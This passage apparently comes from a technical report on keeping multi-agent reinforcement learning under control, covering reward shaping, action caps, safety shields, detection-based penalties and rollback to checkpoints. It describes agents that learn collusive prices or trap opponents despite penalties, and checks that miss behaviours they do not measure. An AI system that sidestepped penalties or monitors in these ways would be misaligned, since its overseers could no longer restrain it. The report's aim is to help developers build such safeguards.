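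The evidence is much weaker for neural networks. The researchers tested them with 25 paired seeds in five environments. In three of these, all small movement and communication tasks, the methods barely differed. In the fourth, an Overcooked kitchen where two cooks must work together to finish a dish, agents with the peer-learning correction had the highest average return, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for ordinary learning. But the median was zero for every method, and a single seed scored 117. Without that seed, the average for the peer-learning correction falls to about 0.1.

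The researchers planned to use a prisoner's dilemma on a two-dimensional map from the Melting Pot benchmark as the fifth environment, but the software wasn't available on their system. They used a simpler repeated prisoner's dilemma from the PettingZoo library instead, and all the methods they tried there ended in mutual defection. This result is little evidence of how the methods would perform on the original task, which was meant to test coordination in space.

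Shaping also requires more information than ordinary learning, because an agent has to estimate what the others are rewarded for and how they learn. A developer who trains all the agents has this information, but one whose agent interacts with other companies' agents usually doesn't. The calculation also gets noisier as the agent looks further ahead.

### Hard limits on actions

Unlike all the methods so far, a hard limit doesn't depend on how the agents respond to incentives, because the program removes an action before the agent can choose it.

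In the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues, for example, a developer could remove all prices above 1.6. Two firms that both charge 1.6 earn about 0.27 each, which is 43% of the way from the Nash profit to the monopoly profit. The algorithms can't exceed that, whether they learn to punish each other, estimate demand badly or reach high prices some other way. Without the cap, they typically got 70% to 90% of the way. But the developer has to know the firms' costs to set the cap. If the cost of a unit rose from 1 to 1.7, the firms would lose money on every sale.

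For some goals, the permitted actions have to depend on the situation. A shield is a program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to danger. To construct one, the developer finds a set $K$ of safe states in which the agents always have at least one joint action that keeps them in $K$:

$$\text{for every } s \in K \text{ there is an } a \text{ such that } s' \in K \text{ whenever } T(s' \mid s, a) > 0$$

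The shield allows only actions that keep the agents in $K$, so if they start in $K$, they never leave. This holds for any policies the agents learn, including chaotic ones.

Shields are harder to build for several agents because the condition involves their joint action. Suppose two warehouse robots arrive at a junction that has room for only one. A central shield can let one robot through and hold the other back. If each robot has its own shield and can't rely on the other to stop, both have to wait, possibly forever. The developer can prevent this with a rule such as "the robot on the left goes first", but that means choosing the convention instead of letting the agents learn it.

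Shields protect only against what the developer has described. In hide-and-seek, blocking agents from grabbing a box while standing on it would have stopped box surfing, but the hiders could still have walled in the motionless seekers. A shield's guarantee also fails if its sensors or its model of the environment is wrong.

A shield changes the training data too. Agents that train behind one never experience the dangerous outcomes, so if someone later removes the shield, the agents may not have learned to avoid those outcomes. The training program also has to record the action the agent actually took. If it records the blocked action with the harmless result of the replacement, the agent learns that the dangerous action is safe.

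### Penalties on named behaviour

A penalty leaves a behaviour available but makes it less attractive. Suppose the behaviour gives an agent a gain of $g$, the penalty is $c$, and the program detects the behaviour with probability $d$. The penalty deters the agent only if $cd > g$. For example, a penalty of 10 that applies 40% of the time doesn't deter a behaviour worth 5. Raising the penalty helps, but it also increases the harm from false alarms, since agents may avoid useful actions that the detector often mistakes for the penalised behaviour.

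When several agents learn, $g$ changes as the others adapt, so a penalty that works early in training may later be too small. A penalty may also delay a behaviour without preventing it. In the food version of hide-and-seek, the penalty for standing near the walls affected how soon the hiders began to trap the seekers, but they still learned to do it. A developer who ended training early might have wrongly concluded that the penalty had prevented the behaviour.

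Agents can also reach the same result in a way the penalty doesn't cover. For instance, penalizing retaliatory price cuts might not lower prices in the pricing game, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found evidence that punishment isn't what keeps prices high.

Some methods adjust the penalty automatically. Let $J_c$ be the average rate of the unwanted behaviour and $b$ the highest rate the developer accepts. After each update, the program changes the penalty $c$ to

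$$\max\big(0,\; c + \eta\,(J_c - b)\big)$$

so that it rises while agents exceed the limit and falls while they stay below it. But the penalty is now one more thing that changes in response to the agents. The two can chase each other, as players do in matching pennies, with the behaviour above the limit for a while and then below it. The average over training can then meet the limit although the last policy doesn't.

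### Pauses and returns to earlier policies

A developer can also let agents learn freely and stop the run if a measurement crosses a threshold. If the program tests the agents every 10,000 updates, a problem the test detects can last at most 10,000 updates before the run stops. The developer can then go back to a checkpoint that passed. This limits the damage from known problems but not from abilities the test doesn't measure.

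To roll back training with several agents, the developer has to restore all of them from the same moment, along with any replay memories. If the developer restores only one agent, its partners will have already adapted to its later policy, a combination that never occurred in the original run. The new run also needs to differ in some way, or it may repeat the failure.

Changing only the seed works if the failure depends on chance. Suppose 30% of continuations from a checkpoint go wrong, and the test detects 90% of the bad runs with no false alarms. If the developer tries new seeds until a run passes, about 4% of accepted runs are still bad. If the test detects only half of the bad runs, the share rises to about 18%. When nearly every continuation fails, the game itself produces the behaviour, and the developer has to change the rewards, the partners or the available actions before training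 again.
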